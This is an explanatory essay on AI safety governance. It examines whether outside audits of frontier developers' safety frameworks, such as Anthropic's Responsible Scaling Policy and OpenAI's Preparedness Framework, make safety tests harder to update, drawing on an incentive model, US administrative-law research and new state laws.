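# Ossification of AI safety procedures once they are audited

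## What are AI safety procedures, and who checks them?

AI safety procedures are the tests, limits and protective measures that companies building the most capable AI models use to try to keep those models from causing severe harm. Many of these companies publish their procedures in a safety framework, which covers how they test for and respond to dangers such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies had a published framework in May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

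The frameworks are new, and the developers who wrote them expect to revise them. Governments and researchers want outsiders to check whether developers do what they promise, but these checks may discourage revision. A developer under outside scrutiny has to justify each change, and even an improvement can look like a retreat, so it may be easier to leave an old test or limit in place, which is ossification. The opposite danger is that developers quietly weaken their frameworks, and outside scrutiny is the obvious remedy for that.

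### From a biology test to a release decision

A framework ties together a test, a threshold, a safeguard and somebody who decides. Biological weapons make the easiest example.

To find out whether a new model would help an amateur make such a weapon, a developer runs a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Staff might ask the model to find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. Or they might have two groups of volunteers plan the work, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare the plans. The developer's framework mostly leaves out such details. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness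 Framework*, OpenAI's document also omits the details of its tests. A developer can therefore replace a test without changing its framework, or let a test become outdated without breaching it.

The test result matters because it helps show whether a model has reached a threshold, the level of capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or other action. Anthropic's lower threshold for biology and chemistry is a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Its higher threshold is a model that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels for each kind of risk. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to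 severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. All these thresholds are defined in words, so somebody has to judge whether a given test score amounts to, for example, "significantly help", and how strict a framework is in practice depends a good deal on that judgement.

Once a model passes the lower threshold, Anthropic promises safeguards. The main ones are classifier guards, which are automatic filters that screen what passes between user and model and block dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users. The company also promises security controls and bounties for people who find ways past the filters. It may change the details as long as the protection stays "equally or more robust". This is sensible, but whoever replaces a filter has to show that the new one is at least as strong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar rule, under which the company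 does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, though how much is sufficient is again a matter of judgement.

The company then decides whether to release the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and rule on the plans that depend on it. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the ordinary shareholders that has a say in who sits on the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already impose similar risks, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders can recommend approving deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections, and the company's leadership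 decides.

Meeting a threshold does sometimes change what a company must do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

### Compliance and adequacy

Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of review that an outsider can do. A compliance review checks whether the developer followed its framework, and an adequacy review checks whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, are adequate for the risks in question.

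The developer might have written the biology test when people used models by typing questions into a chat window, and made it up of such questions. Two years later, people might be able to give a model a set of tools and let it work alone for a day. If the new model scores below the threshold on the old questions, the developer can release it without the filters. A compliance reviewer would then find that staff ran the prescribed test and recorded the score, and that the right officer signed the release. The reviewer could only conclude that the developer complied fully, even though the framework was outdated.

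A more thorough compliance review would not help here. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do such a review. The reviewer can work from the framework as it stands, turn it into a list of controls and check each one, or turn it into a set of processes and grade how mature each is. All three use the framework as the standard. They also warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security, but in the imaginary case above, an accurate review creates one too.

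Compliance reviews are still useful, because breaking safety commitments is a danger in its own right. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and a reviewer may also notice lapses that the company has missed. But a clean compliance record is weak evidence that a framework has kept up with the models, and it may even give the developer a reason not to revise the framework.

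Anthropic has committed to some outside review of both compliance and adequacy. Roughly once a year, it will commission a third party to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models every three to six months, and it is working towards having outsiders comment on their reasoning and on the overall level of risk. That is much closer to an adequacy review. Anthropic is firmly obliged to get this outside review of a report only when the report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, or when the Trust requests a review.

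### Who checks now

Companies do most of the checking themselves. Anthropic reviews its own implementation of the policy, lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, sends its board quarterly updates on those reports, and shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. The people involved in these checks know the most about what the company does but are the least independent of it.

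Specialist evaluation organisations also do some of the checking. One of them, METR, measures what AI models can do and how risky they are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined how Anthropic had assessed the danger of models that speed up AI research. Anthropic supplied a private version of its August report and extensive non-public data, and kept the right to redact non-public information from what METR published. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two organisations therefore agreed about the risk but possibly not about whether the threshold had been crossed. A threshold is only a proxy for risk, so a model can cross it while the risk remains low. A compliance reviewer who accepted Anthropic's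 own reading of the threshold would have had no such disagreement to report.

OpenAI has begun something similar. On 16 November 2026, it announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In the pilot, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and its models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend).

Government institutes also test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release. The administration announced these agreements on 5 May 2026, according to the consultancy EY. An executive order of 2 June then asked developers for a month of such access; an earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive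 order* (2026). The government had still not published its framework for these reviews on 9 September, when advocacy groups, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), urged the president to release it. Early access lets officials find out what a model can do, but access alone doesn't show whether the developer kept to its own framework.

External auditors are the newest group to check AI safety procedures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who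 assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The accord is voluntary, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them (with SpaceX in place of xAI). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The last date is only a target, as the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January to review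 compliance with the accord (White House statement, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Under the accord, auditors check a company's controls but need not judge its safety framework as a whole. Companies are to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may start work while their clients are still writing the rules to be checked.

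Very little external auditing of safety frameworks had taken place by December 2026. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "auditing" only for rigorous checks by third parties with deep access to non-public information. They found in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. They propose four levels of assurance for audits, place the best current practice at the lowest, and consider the top two not yet feasible. Homewood and colleagues could name only two companies, Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42, that had committed to outside compliance reviews by May 2025. METR's review met Brundage and colleagues' definition of an audit but covered only one section of one report. In December 2026, OpenAI's pilot was a few weeks old, and the accord's deadline for hiring auditors had not passed. Anthropic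 calls external review of its Risk Reports an experiment, for which no well-established organisations or procedures exist.

There are therefore few audits to show how auditing affects frameworks. Indirect evidence comes from how AI developers treat their public promises and from industries where auditors have worked for decades. The strongest advocates of auditing AI developers take the risk of ossification seriously. Brundage and colleagues list, as the first of their urgent challenges, keeping auditing from becoming "a checkbox exercise" or falling behind changes in the industry.

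### Ossification and loosening

A procedure has ossified when it stays unchanged because changing it is burdensome, even though a better one is available. A test that stays in use because it still works has not ossified, nor has a bad test that nobody knows how to improve, which is a research problem. Loosening is a revision that lowers what a framework requires without a matching fall in risk, so dropping a safeguard because the danger has gone does not count.

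Safety frameworks as whole documents have not ossified so far. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic has also reworded two of its thresholds since its previous risk report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). If any ossification has already happened, it would be in particular tests and limits. If not, it would come later, once audits are routine.

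The same edit can look like either a cure for ossification or a loosening of the procedure. Suppose a developer's models all score near the top on a set of biology questions, so the questions no longer separate safer models from more dangerous ones. The developer replaces them with an exercise in planning laboratory work. This looks like the kind of change an ossified developer would fail to make. But suppose also that the current model scored above the threshold on the old questions and scores below it on the new exercise. The developer is then no longer required to use output filters, and an outsider who sees only the two versions of the procedure has good reason to call the change loosening.

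Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy relied on AI Safety Levels, fixed tiers of protection that a model had to have once it reached a given capability. The third version, from February 2026, instead centres its recommendations for the industry on making strong arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic defends the change by saying that nobody can yet specify the right tests and safeguards in advance. If so, the company dropped a scheme that had been fixed too early. A sceptic would answer that fixed levels gave outsiders a definite standard to hold the company to, and that the standard for a strong argument can be loosened. Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment.

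Settling either case takes evidence about whether the risk went up or down, which comparing the two texts cannot provide. Gathering that evidence is the adequacy reviewer's job. A compliance reviewer can confirm that the board approved the change and the company published it, and will then measure the developer against the new text.

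## Why would an audit make a procedure harder to change?

Suppose the staff who run a developer's biology test think of a better one. If nobody outside the company looks at the test, replacing it is easy. Someone writes the new questions, the team tries them on a current model, a manager agrees, and the next model gets the new test. Once an auditor checks the company's testing, most of these steps take longer and carry more risk. Nobody has measured this effect at an AI developer, so the case for expecting it comes from reasoning about incentives and the experience of government agencies.

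### How the costs build up

An auditor needs a fixed procedure to check against. Before the audit, much of a safety test may exist only as habit, such as how many attempts the model gets at each question or who grades an unclear answer. The company writes these habits down so that the auditor can check whether staff follow them. If staff later depart from the written version, the auditor has a discrepancy to report, even if the change is an improvement. To avoid that, the company has to revise the written version first.

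To change the baseline, staff have to rewrite the instructions and the grading guide, retrain the people who use them, and correct any other document that refers to the old version. They also need evidence that the new test works, though perhaps nobody asked for such evidence when the company adopted the old one.

The auditor then has to accept the change. The company's biologists may know from long experience that the old questions are too easy, but an auditor needs documentation. Auditors also have reason to be cautious. Outsiders will blame them along with the company if they approve a change that turns out to have weakened the test, but hardly anyone will notice if they hold up a good one.

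Blame is just as uneven inside the company. If a model passes the standard biology test and later helps someone make a weapon, everyone who accepted that test shares the blame, but if one manager had recently introduced the test, that manager would have to justify the choice. A manager who believes a new test is somewhat better may still keep the old one because it is a defensible method, one that is easy to justify to a reviewer whether or not it is the most effective.

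Changing a test also means that new results cannot be compared directly with earlier ones. If last year's model scored 40 on the old questions and this year's scores 55 on the new ones, an auditor cannot tell from those scores whether the danger grew. An auditor who is following the trend therefore has a reason to prefer the old questions.

Some of these obstacles would exist without an auditor. Staff need retraining after any change, and a developer that has published its framework faces criticism for weakening it. An audit mainly adds a detailed baseline, which covers practices that the public framework leaves out, and a person whose job is to notice departures from it.

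### An illustrative model

A small model shows how these costs interact. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no data. Suppose a developer revises a procedure only if the benefit to the developer exceeds

c + fL

where c is the cost of the paperwork, f is the chance that reviewers call the change a weakening, and L is what the developer loses if they do, for example through bad publicity or a delayed release. Let c be 3 and L be 20, and let reviewers judge 80% of changes correctly. They wrongly object to an improvement 20% of the time, so an improvement costs 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 7. They rightly object to a loosening 80% of the time, so a loosening costs 3 + 0.8 × 20 = 19.

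| Case | Cost of an improvement | Cost of a loosening |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewers | 3 | 3 |
| Reviewers right 50% of the time | 13 | 13 |
| Reviewers right 80% of the time | 7 | 19 |
| Reviewers right 95% of the time | 4 | 22 |
| 80%, with paperwork costing 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 80%, with a loss of 40 | 11 | 35 |

The procedure ossifies when there are reviewers who are right four times out of five, because an improvement worth 5 to the developer does not go ahead, although it would if there were no reviewers.

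More accurate reviewers make it easier to improve a procedure and harder to loosen it. More paperwork deters both changes equally, since raising c from 3 to 8 adds 5 to the burden of each. A bigger penalty falls mostly on loosening, but it also raises the burden of an improvement from 7 to 11. So anyone who wants to discourage loosening without freezing procedures would do better to pay for expert reviewers than to ask for longer forms.

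Only the developer's own benefit counts here, and I expect this to be where the model matters most in practice. A better biology test mostly benefits the public, while a looser one might let the company release a product a month earlier. If the better test is worth 5 to the company and the looser one 30, reviewers who are right 80% of the time stop the improvement and fail to deter the loosening. If they are right 95% of the time, both changes go ahead.

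Reviewers may be better at judging one kind of change than the other. Suppose they are suspicious, and catch 95% of loosenings but also object to 40% of improvements. The burden is then 22 for a loosening and 11 for an improvement. Auditors who expect blame for the loosenings they miss, but not for the improvements they obstruct, have a reason to become more suspicious.

How outsiders read an objection also matters. Suppose developers propose 100 changes, of which 70 are improvements and 30 are loosenings. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time would object to 14 of the improvements and 24 of the loosenings. A newspaper that treated all 38 objections as proof of backsliding would be wrong about 14 of them, or 37%. The reviewers would also let six loosenings through. If they were right 95% of the time, about 11% of their objections would be to improvements.

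These shares assume the mix of proposals stays the same, which it probably wouldn't, because developers would stop proposing changes that weren't worth the trouble, starting with small improvements. If a change must be worth more than 7 to justify proposing it, ten separate improvements worth 2 each would all fail, but a single package worth 20 would pass easily. This gives developers a reason to save changes up for a big rewrite and keep using the outdated versions until then. Big rewrites are also harder to judge. If accuracy drops to 60% for a package, a loosening would need to be worth only 15 to the developer, instead of 19, to justify slipping it through.

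The model omits the blame that follows if a revised procedure later fails, which would further discourage change. It also omits any credit a developer earns when a respected reviewer approves a change, which would encourage change.

### Where the theory comes from

The word "ossification" came to be used for this problem in American administrative law. Federal agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make binding regulations mostly through "notice and comment", in which they publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and then publish a final rule with an explanation. By statute, the explanation need only be "concise" and "general". But in the early 1970s, federal courts began taking what they called a "hard look" at agencies' reasoning. Judges wanted detailed explanations, attention to alternatives, and strong justifications for departing from past decisions. If an agency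 fell short, they could strike down the rule or send it back.

The legal scholar Thomas McGarity gave the classic account of what this did to agencies in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). He argued that by the 1990s, procedures, required analyses and outside reviews had made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies had begun looking for ways around it. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, set out his reasoning in more detail. An agency that expects a hostile court makes a "Herculean effort" to assemble evidence and draft its explanation. The effort causes delay, and the prospect of it leads agencies to abandon proposals, issue fewer rules, or make policy by less formal means.

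McGarity later applied the argument to revising existing rules in *The human cost of regulatory ossification*, written for the Center for Progressive Reform. He argued that agencies have less reason to revise rules when each revision means a new rulemaking, and that experiments become riskier when any change is likely to be slow and costly. For example, he says the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has effectively given up making rules unless a statute requires them, and instead orders recalls of defective cars. Its record in court gave it a reason to switch, since a study cited by Yackee and Yackee found that it lost six of twelve cases about rules but only one about a recall.

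Many specialists shared McGarity's view. ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, wrote in Recommendation 93-4 that informed observers generally agreed rulemaking had become slower and less effective. Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, described how agencies' explanations have grown much longer as agencies try to protect themselves from critical courts. Shapiro and Murphy (2016), in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, complained more harshly that agencies waste time and resources on explanations that are impenetrable anyway.

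But hard look review has also stopped an agency from loosening a rule. In *State Farm*, the 1983 case in which the Supreme Court is widely thought to have endorsed this kind of review, the highway safety agency had withdrawn a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons for the withdrawal.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power looked at the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors can rarely judge the quality of medicine or teaching directly, so they check the systems an organisation uses to control its own work. The organisation has to produce records and procedures that make it auditable. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. Sometimes people reshape their work to suit what auditors can check. At other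 times a few staff produce the paperwork while everyone else carries on as before.

Sociologists call this separation of paperwork and practice decoupling. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because society expects them, then keep those procedures loosely connected to daily work so that the work can go on.

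If the audit took over at an AI developer, the biology team would keep using the outdated test because the auditor checks it. If paperwork and practice separated, the team might run the outdated test for the auditor and rely on a better one for its real decisions. Safety would suffer less then, but the auditor would be certifying a test that no longer affected those decisions. Power's book is an interpretation of what was happening in British institutions, and it gives no estimate of how often either outcome occurs.

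### Did rulemaking really ossify?

Most of the early evidence for McGarity's theory came from case studies of troubled rules. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, a law professor and a political scientist, wanted to know whether ordinary rules had the same problems. They collected 2,792 proposed and 2,718 final notice-and-comment rules from 1950 to 1990 from the US Department of the Interior, which deals with matters such as national parks, endangered species and mining. They compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in.

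The department proposed an average of about 72 rules a year in 1955–1975 and 111 a year in 1976–1990, whereas the number should have fallen if the theory was right. It should also have abandoned more of its proposals, but the share it completed barely changed, from nearly 89% to nearly 88%. Yackee and Yackee also found no general move towards press releases, internal orders and other informal substitutes, although they call that test preliminary.

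The department took longer to finish rules after 1976. Before then, it finished about 80% of rules within 200 days of proposing them. Afterwards it finished about 40% in that time, and it took roughly two years to finish 90%. Explanations also got longer, with the average National Park Service proposal growing from 1,161 words to 3,206 and the average final rule from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the Park Service could respond to public comments by stating that it had considered all relevant matters, but in 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in one Washington park.

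Yackee and Yackee do not regard the delay as proof of ossification. McGarity had written that rules once took a year or two and might now take five. By that standard the department was doing well, since only 17 of its rules took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee also suggest that the longer explanations may have led to better-informed public comment. That seems fair, but the fall from 80% to 40% is large and matches what the theory predicted.

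The figures on volume are weaker evidence than they look, because agencies may issue more rules when Congress demands them, even as each rule becomes harder to make. Much of the growth came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had to issue many rules under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. McGarity made a version of this objection to the Yackees, telling them he was claiming that rulemaking is worse than it should be, rather than worse than it used to be. The Yackees tried to account for changing demand by using mentions of the agencies in Congress and surveys of the public mood, but they admit that these are rough measures.

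Richard Pierce, another leading proponent of the theory, raised a different objection. His reply, *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), was published alongside the study and argued that the problem affects only controversial, high-stakes rules. There are about a hundred of these a year across the government, so a dataset full of routine rules would hide the problem. Pierce also pointed out that the Yackees measured time from the proposal, by which point an agency may have spent years preparing for court. In a study of 90 EPA rules that he cites, the period before the proposal averaged four years and the period after it a year and a half. Yackee and Yackee had conceded both limits. Pierce conceded that most studies of high-stakes rules had covered only one or a few cases, so his narrower version of the theory was largely untested as well.

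Pierce's earlier reasoning has the same form as c + fL. An agency that expects a rule to take five to ten years, and then to have only an even chance of surviving in court, will make few rules. Yackee and Yackee's evidence suggests that the legal risk was lower. A judge on the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of these cases put the share of challenged decisions it sent back at 22%. A study of 61 rules that the same court returned to agencies between 1985 and 1995 found that the agencies recovered at least part of what they had wanted in all but five cases. Agencies may have acted on their fears instead of the actual odds, and AI developers might do the same.

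Other broad tests have mostly gone against the theory. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study of 150 EPA rules from 1992 that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Yackee and Yackee studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, at least at first. They have suggested that the constraints may focus an agency on the rules politicians care about. An approaching audit might similarly push a developer to finish an overdue revision. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), Yackee and Yackee surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and again concluded that fears of ossification may be exaggerated, though this evidence relies on officials' reports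 about their own agencies.

All of these studies deal with making rules in general. The closest parallel to an outdated AI test is an existing rule that needs updating. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), by Wagner, West and colleagues including McGarity, studied how agencies revise such rules. It followed 183 rules from the EPA, the workplace safety regulator and the communications regulator. The agencies had revised 73% of them at least once, and had made 462 revisions in all. Some were trivial, such as changing an "of" to an "or" in a table, but others were substantial. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agencies leave their rules alone once they have made them.

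The way agencies made the revisions is less reassuring, because only a third went through formal notice and comment. For most of the rest, agencies could rely on an exception for changes too minor to interest the public, whose limits courts enforce loosely. The EPA's rules on how manufacturers must test chemicals are especially close to the AI case. The agency had revised every one of them, mostly by agreement with the manufacturers, and it generally published the new wording without explaining it. It revised one rule five times in six years without inviting comment. Each change looked minor, but Wagner and colleagues judged that together they appeared significant.

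Raso (2015), in *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures*, found a similar pattern across rules in general. Where a lawsuit was unlikely, agencies had avoided the formal procedures for more than 90% of rules, and they avoided them less often as the threat of a lawsuit grew. This fits the view that officials weigh the burden of scrutiny and take an easier route if they can find one. Close review of one route to change therefore seems more likely to move revisions to other routes than to stop them, and nobody may notice if a procedure is loosened through those routes.

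### How a company differs from an agency

Some of the differences suggest that AI developers' procedures would ossify less than agencies' rules. A developer hires its own auditor, as the companies in the White House accord are to do, whereas an agency cannot choose its judges. A court can also strike down an agency's rule, but an auditor's adverse opinion does not cancel a company's procedure. Developers also have more ways to make changes informally, because they can alter most details of their tests without revising their published frameworks. An audit removes those options only if the auditor checks the details.

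Industry often fights a new rule because it would have to bear the cost. When a developer writes its own rules, opposition comes instead from outsiders, who mostly worry that the rules will become too weak. They are unlikely to object if the company adds a test, and much more likely to object if it drops one. An audited developer might therefore keep its outdated tests while adding new ones, until staff spend much of their time on tests that are no longer informative.

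Other differences make ossification more worrying for AI. Changes to a test for weapons capabilities are more like Pierce's controversial, high-stakes rules than routine rules about parks. Delay also does more harm, because a test of AI models that took a year to replace could be out of date long before its replacement arrived, while a rule on park signs can wait a year without much harm.

Agencies also get far more help than AI developers do in noticing that a rule is out of date. Wagner and colleagues found that letters, petitions and negotiations with affected groups prompted many of the revisions they studied. Companies that have to obey a bad rule know what it contains and have a strong reason to complain. Few people outside an AI developer know what is in its biology test, and the staff who do know would have to do the paperwork to change it.

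## What must a developer do to change its safety framework?

Until recently, a developer that wanted to rewrite its safety framework had to follow only its own rules. Since January 2026, American states have also begun to regulate revisions, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers them. These rules mostly require a developer to publish the change, give reasons for it, and follow whichever version is in force. None of them requires the developer to ask permission first.

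### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It places the most duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires these companies to publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including their thresholds, their safeguards and how they update the framework. They must also comply with the framework they publish.

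A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it can meet this requirement without changing anything. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. A developer could therefore replace a strict threshold with a lax one and explain why up to 30 days later, provided the explanation wasn't materially false or misleading.

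The law does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) points out, so the company decides, at least at first, which edits need explaining. This gap may last, because the three definitions that a state department must consider updating each year all concern which models and companies the law covers, according to the copy of the law in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

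A company that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties. The same penalty applies to false statements about compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework can still violate it.

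In terms of the model c + fL, revising a framework under SB 53 takes little paperwork and carries a small legal penalty. The law makes it riskier to depart from a framework than to change it. A developer that has committed to a particular test and then thinks of a better one should therefore revise the framework before running the new test. The developer would have less trouble switching tests if its framework had not named one.

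The EU's rules are more demanding. Developers can use the *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security must assess at least every 12 months whether their framework is adequate and whether staff are following it, and must do so sooner if they have reason to think that either is no longer true. They must record what changed and why in a changelog for every update, even a small one, and send the European Commission's AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days.

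The Code also calls for a framework to be at least state of the art. A developer that fully followed an outdated framework would satisfy a compliance reviewer in California but would not meet the Code's standard. This is the only rule here aimed directly at ossification, though developers assess for themselves whether they meet it.

New York's RAISE Act, whose amended version was signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, according to Davis Polk. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendments bring the Act into line with California's law, so changing a framework will probably involve much the same steps in both states. But New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power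 to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use that power to specify which changes a developer has to justify.

Neither state requires audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly compliance audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. Illinois passed its own law in July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state to mandate independent audits of these developers. The Illinois law has the same yearly review and 30-day deadline for justifying changes as California's, and both the framework duties and the audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois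 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). American developers will then, for the first time, have to justify their revisions to the public while an auditor is legally required to check their work.

### Who approves a change inside the company

Under Anthropic's own rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect, a stricter deadline than California's, and records the differences in a changelog. The rules make no exception for small edits, so the board had to approve even version 3.1, which mostly clarified wording that readers had found unclear. Judging by the number of new versions in 2026, board approval is not much of an obstacle.

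The published record is most helpful for small changes. Anthropic (2026) provides marked-up comparisons for most of its minor revisions but not for the complete rewrite of February 2026, where one would be hard to use. The changelog entry for the rewrite is two sentences long and links to a separate explanation. The company also chooses how to describe its edits. It called the May 2025 version a "minor revision", although that version narrowed the list of attackers that one of the company's security standards had to withstand. Under SB 53, whether a company owes the public a justification depends on the same kind of judgement.

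At OpenAI, the procedure depends on which of two documents is changing. The Preparedness Framework is the company's own policy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates to it, and the April 2025 version came with a list of the main changes. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet legal requirements. Safety staff, security staff, lawyers and executives can all propose changes to it, but the legal department runs the process and decides which updates are needed. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

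Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had reached version 3.0 by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under version 2.0, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) quoted, company councils approve the plans for responding to a dangerous model, and one of them periodically reviews how the company carries out the framework. It is less clear who approves a new version of the framework.

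Anthropic has divided its documents in the same way as OpenAI. When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet that law and other regulatory requirements. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that describes what the company thinks best practice should be. The two documents define "catastrophic risk" differently. The term has its plain meaning in the voluntary policy, whereas SB 53 sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

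### Replacing the biology test

Anthropic had trouble with this kind of change in 2024, before any of these laws applied. Its first policy specified placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work autonomously. Staff replaced them with tasks that the company considered a stronger test. The policy arguably required staff to update its text as well, but they did not. When the company reviewed its first year under the policy, it listed the replacement among the cases where it had not fully followed the letter of the policy.

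The company responded by making the policy less specific. From October 2024, the policy no longer relied on tests named in advance because, according to the changelog, the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This is good evidence that a written commitment can penalise a developer for using a better test, though this commitment was voluntary and was checked by the company itself rather than an auditor. The case is poor evidence of ossification, since staff changed the test anyway and the company then changed the rule. The more flexible policy also left outsiders without a specific promise that they could check.

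A developer that replaced its biology test today would do very different amounts of paperwork depending on whether its framework named the old one.

| Rules | If the framework names no test | If the framework names the old test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The next model's transparency report summarises the assessment and its results | Edit the framework first; if the change is material, publish it with a justification within 30 days |
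| EU Code | The new test appears in the model's safety report | Add a changelog entry with reasons and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days |
| Anthropic's policy | The next Risk Report covers the new test and its results | Get the board's approval, then publish the new version and a changelog entry by the date it takes effect |
| OpenAI's governance framework | The model report gives the results | Go through the legal department; if the change is material, present it to both boards and publish a justification within 30 days |

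New York's rules should resemble California's from 2027.

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework names a biology test, so replacing one requires only the lighter paperwork. The Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's biology tests, which cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, but only as an example. For each automated test, OpenAI also decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Staff who replaced a test would have to choose a new score, and a lenient choice could weaken the procedure without any change to the framework's text.

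Changing the wording of a threshold is therefore harder than changing the test that helps decide whether a model has reached it. Anthropic had to issue a new version of its policy in May 2026 to reword its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. No step in the table involves giving the old and new tests to the same model, so readers could not compare the results.

Laws and published frameworks seldom stop developers from replacing outdated tests, so the written rules are currently a weak cause of ossification. That could change once audits turn internal procedures into a detailed baseline, because replacing a test in those procedures would then be like replacing one named in a framework.

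### The dispute over OpenAI's wording

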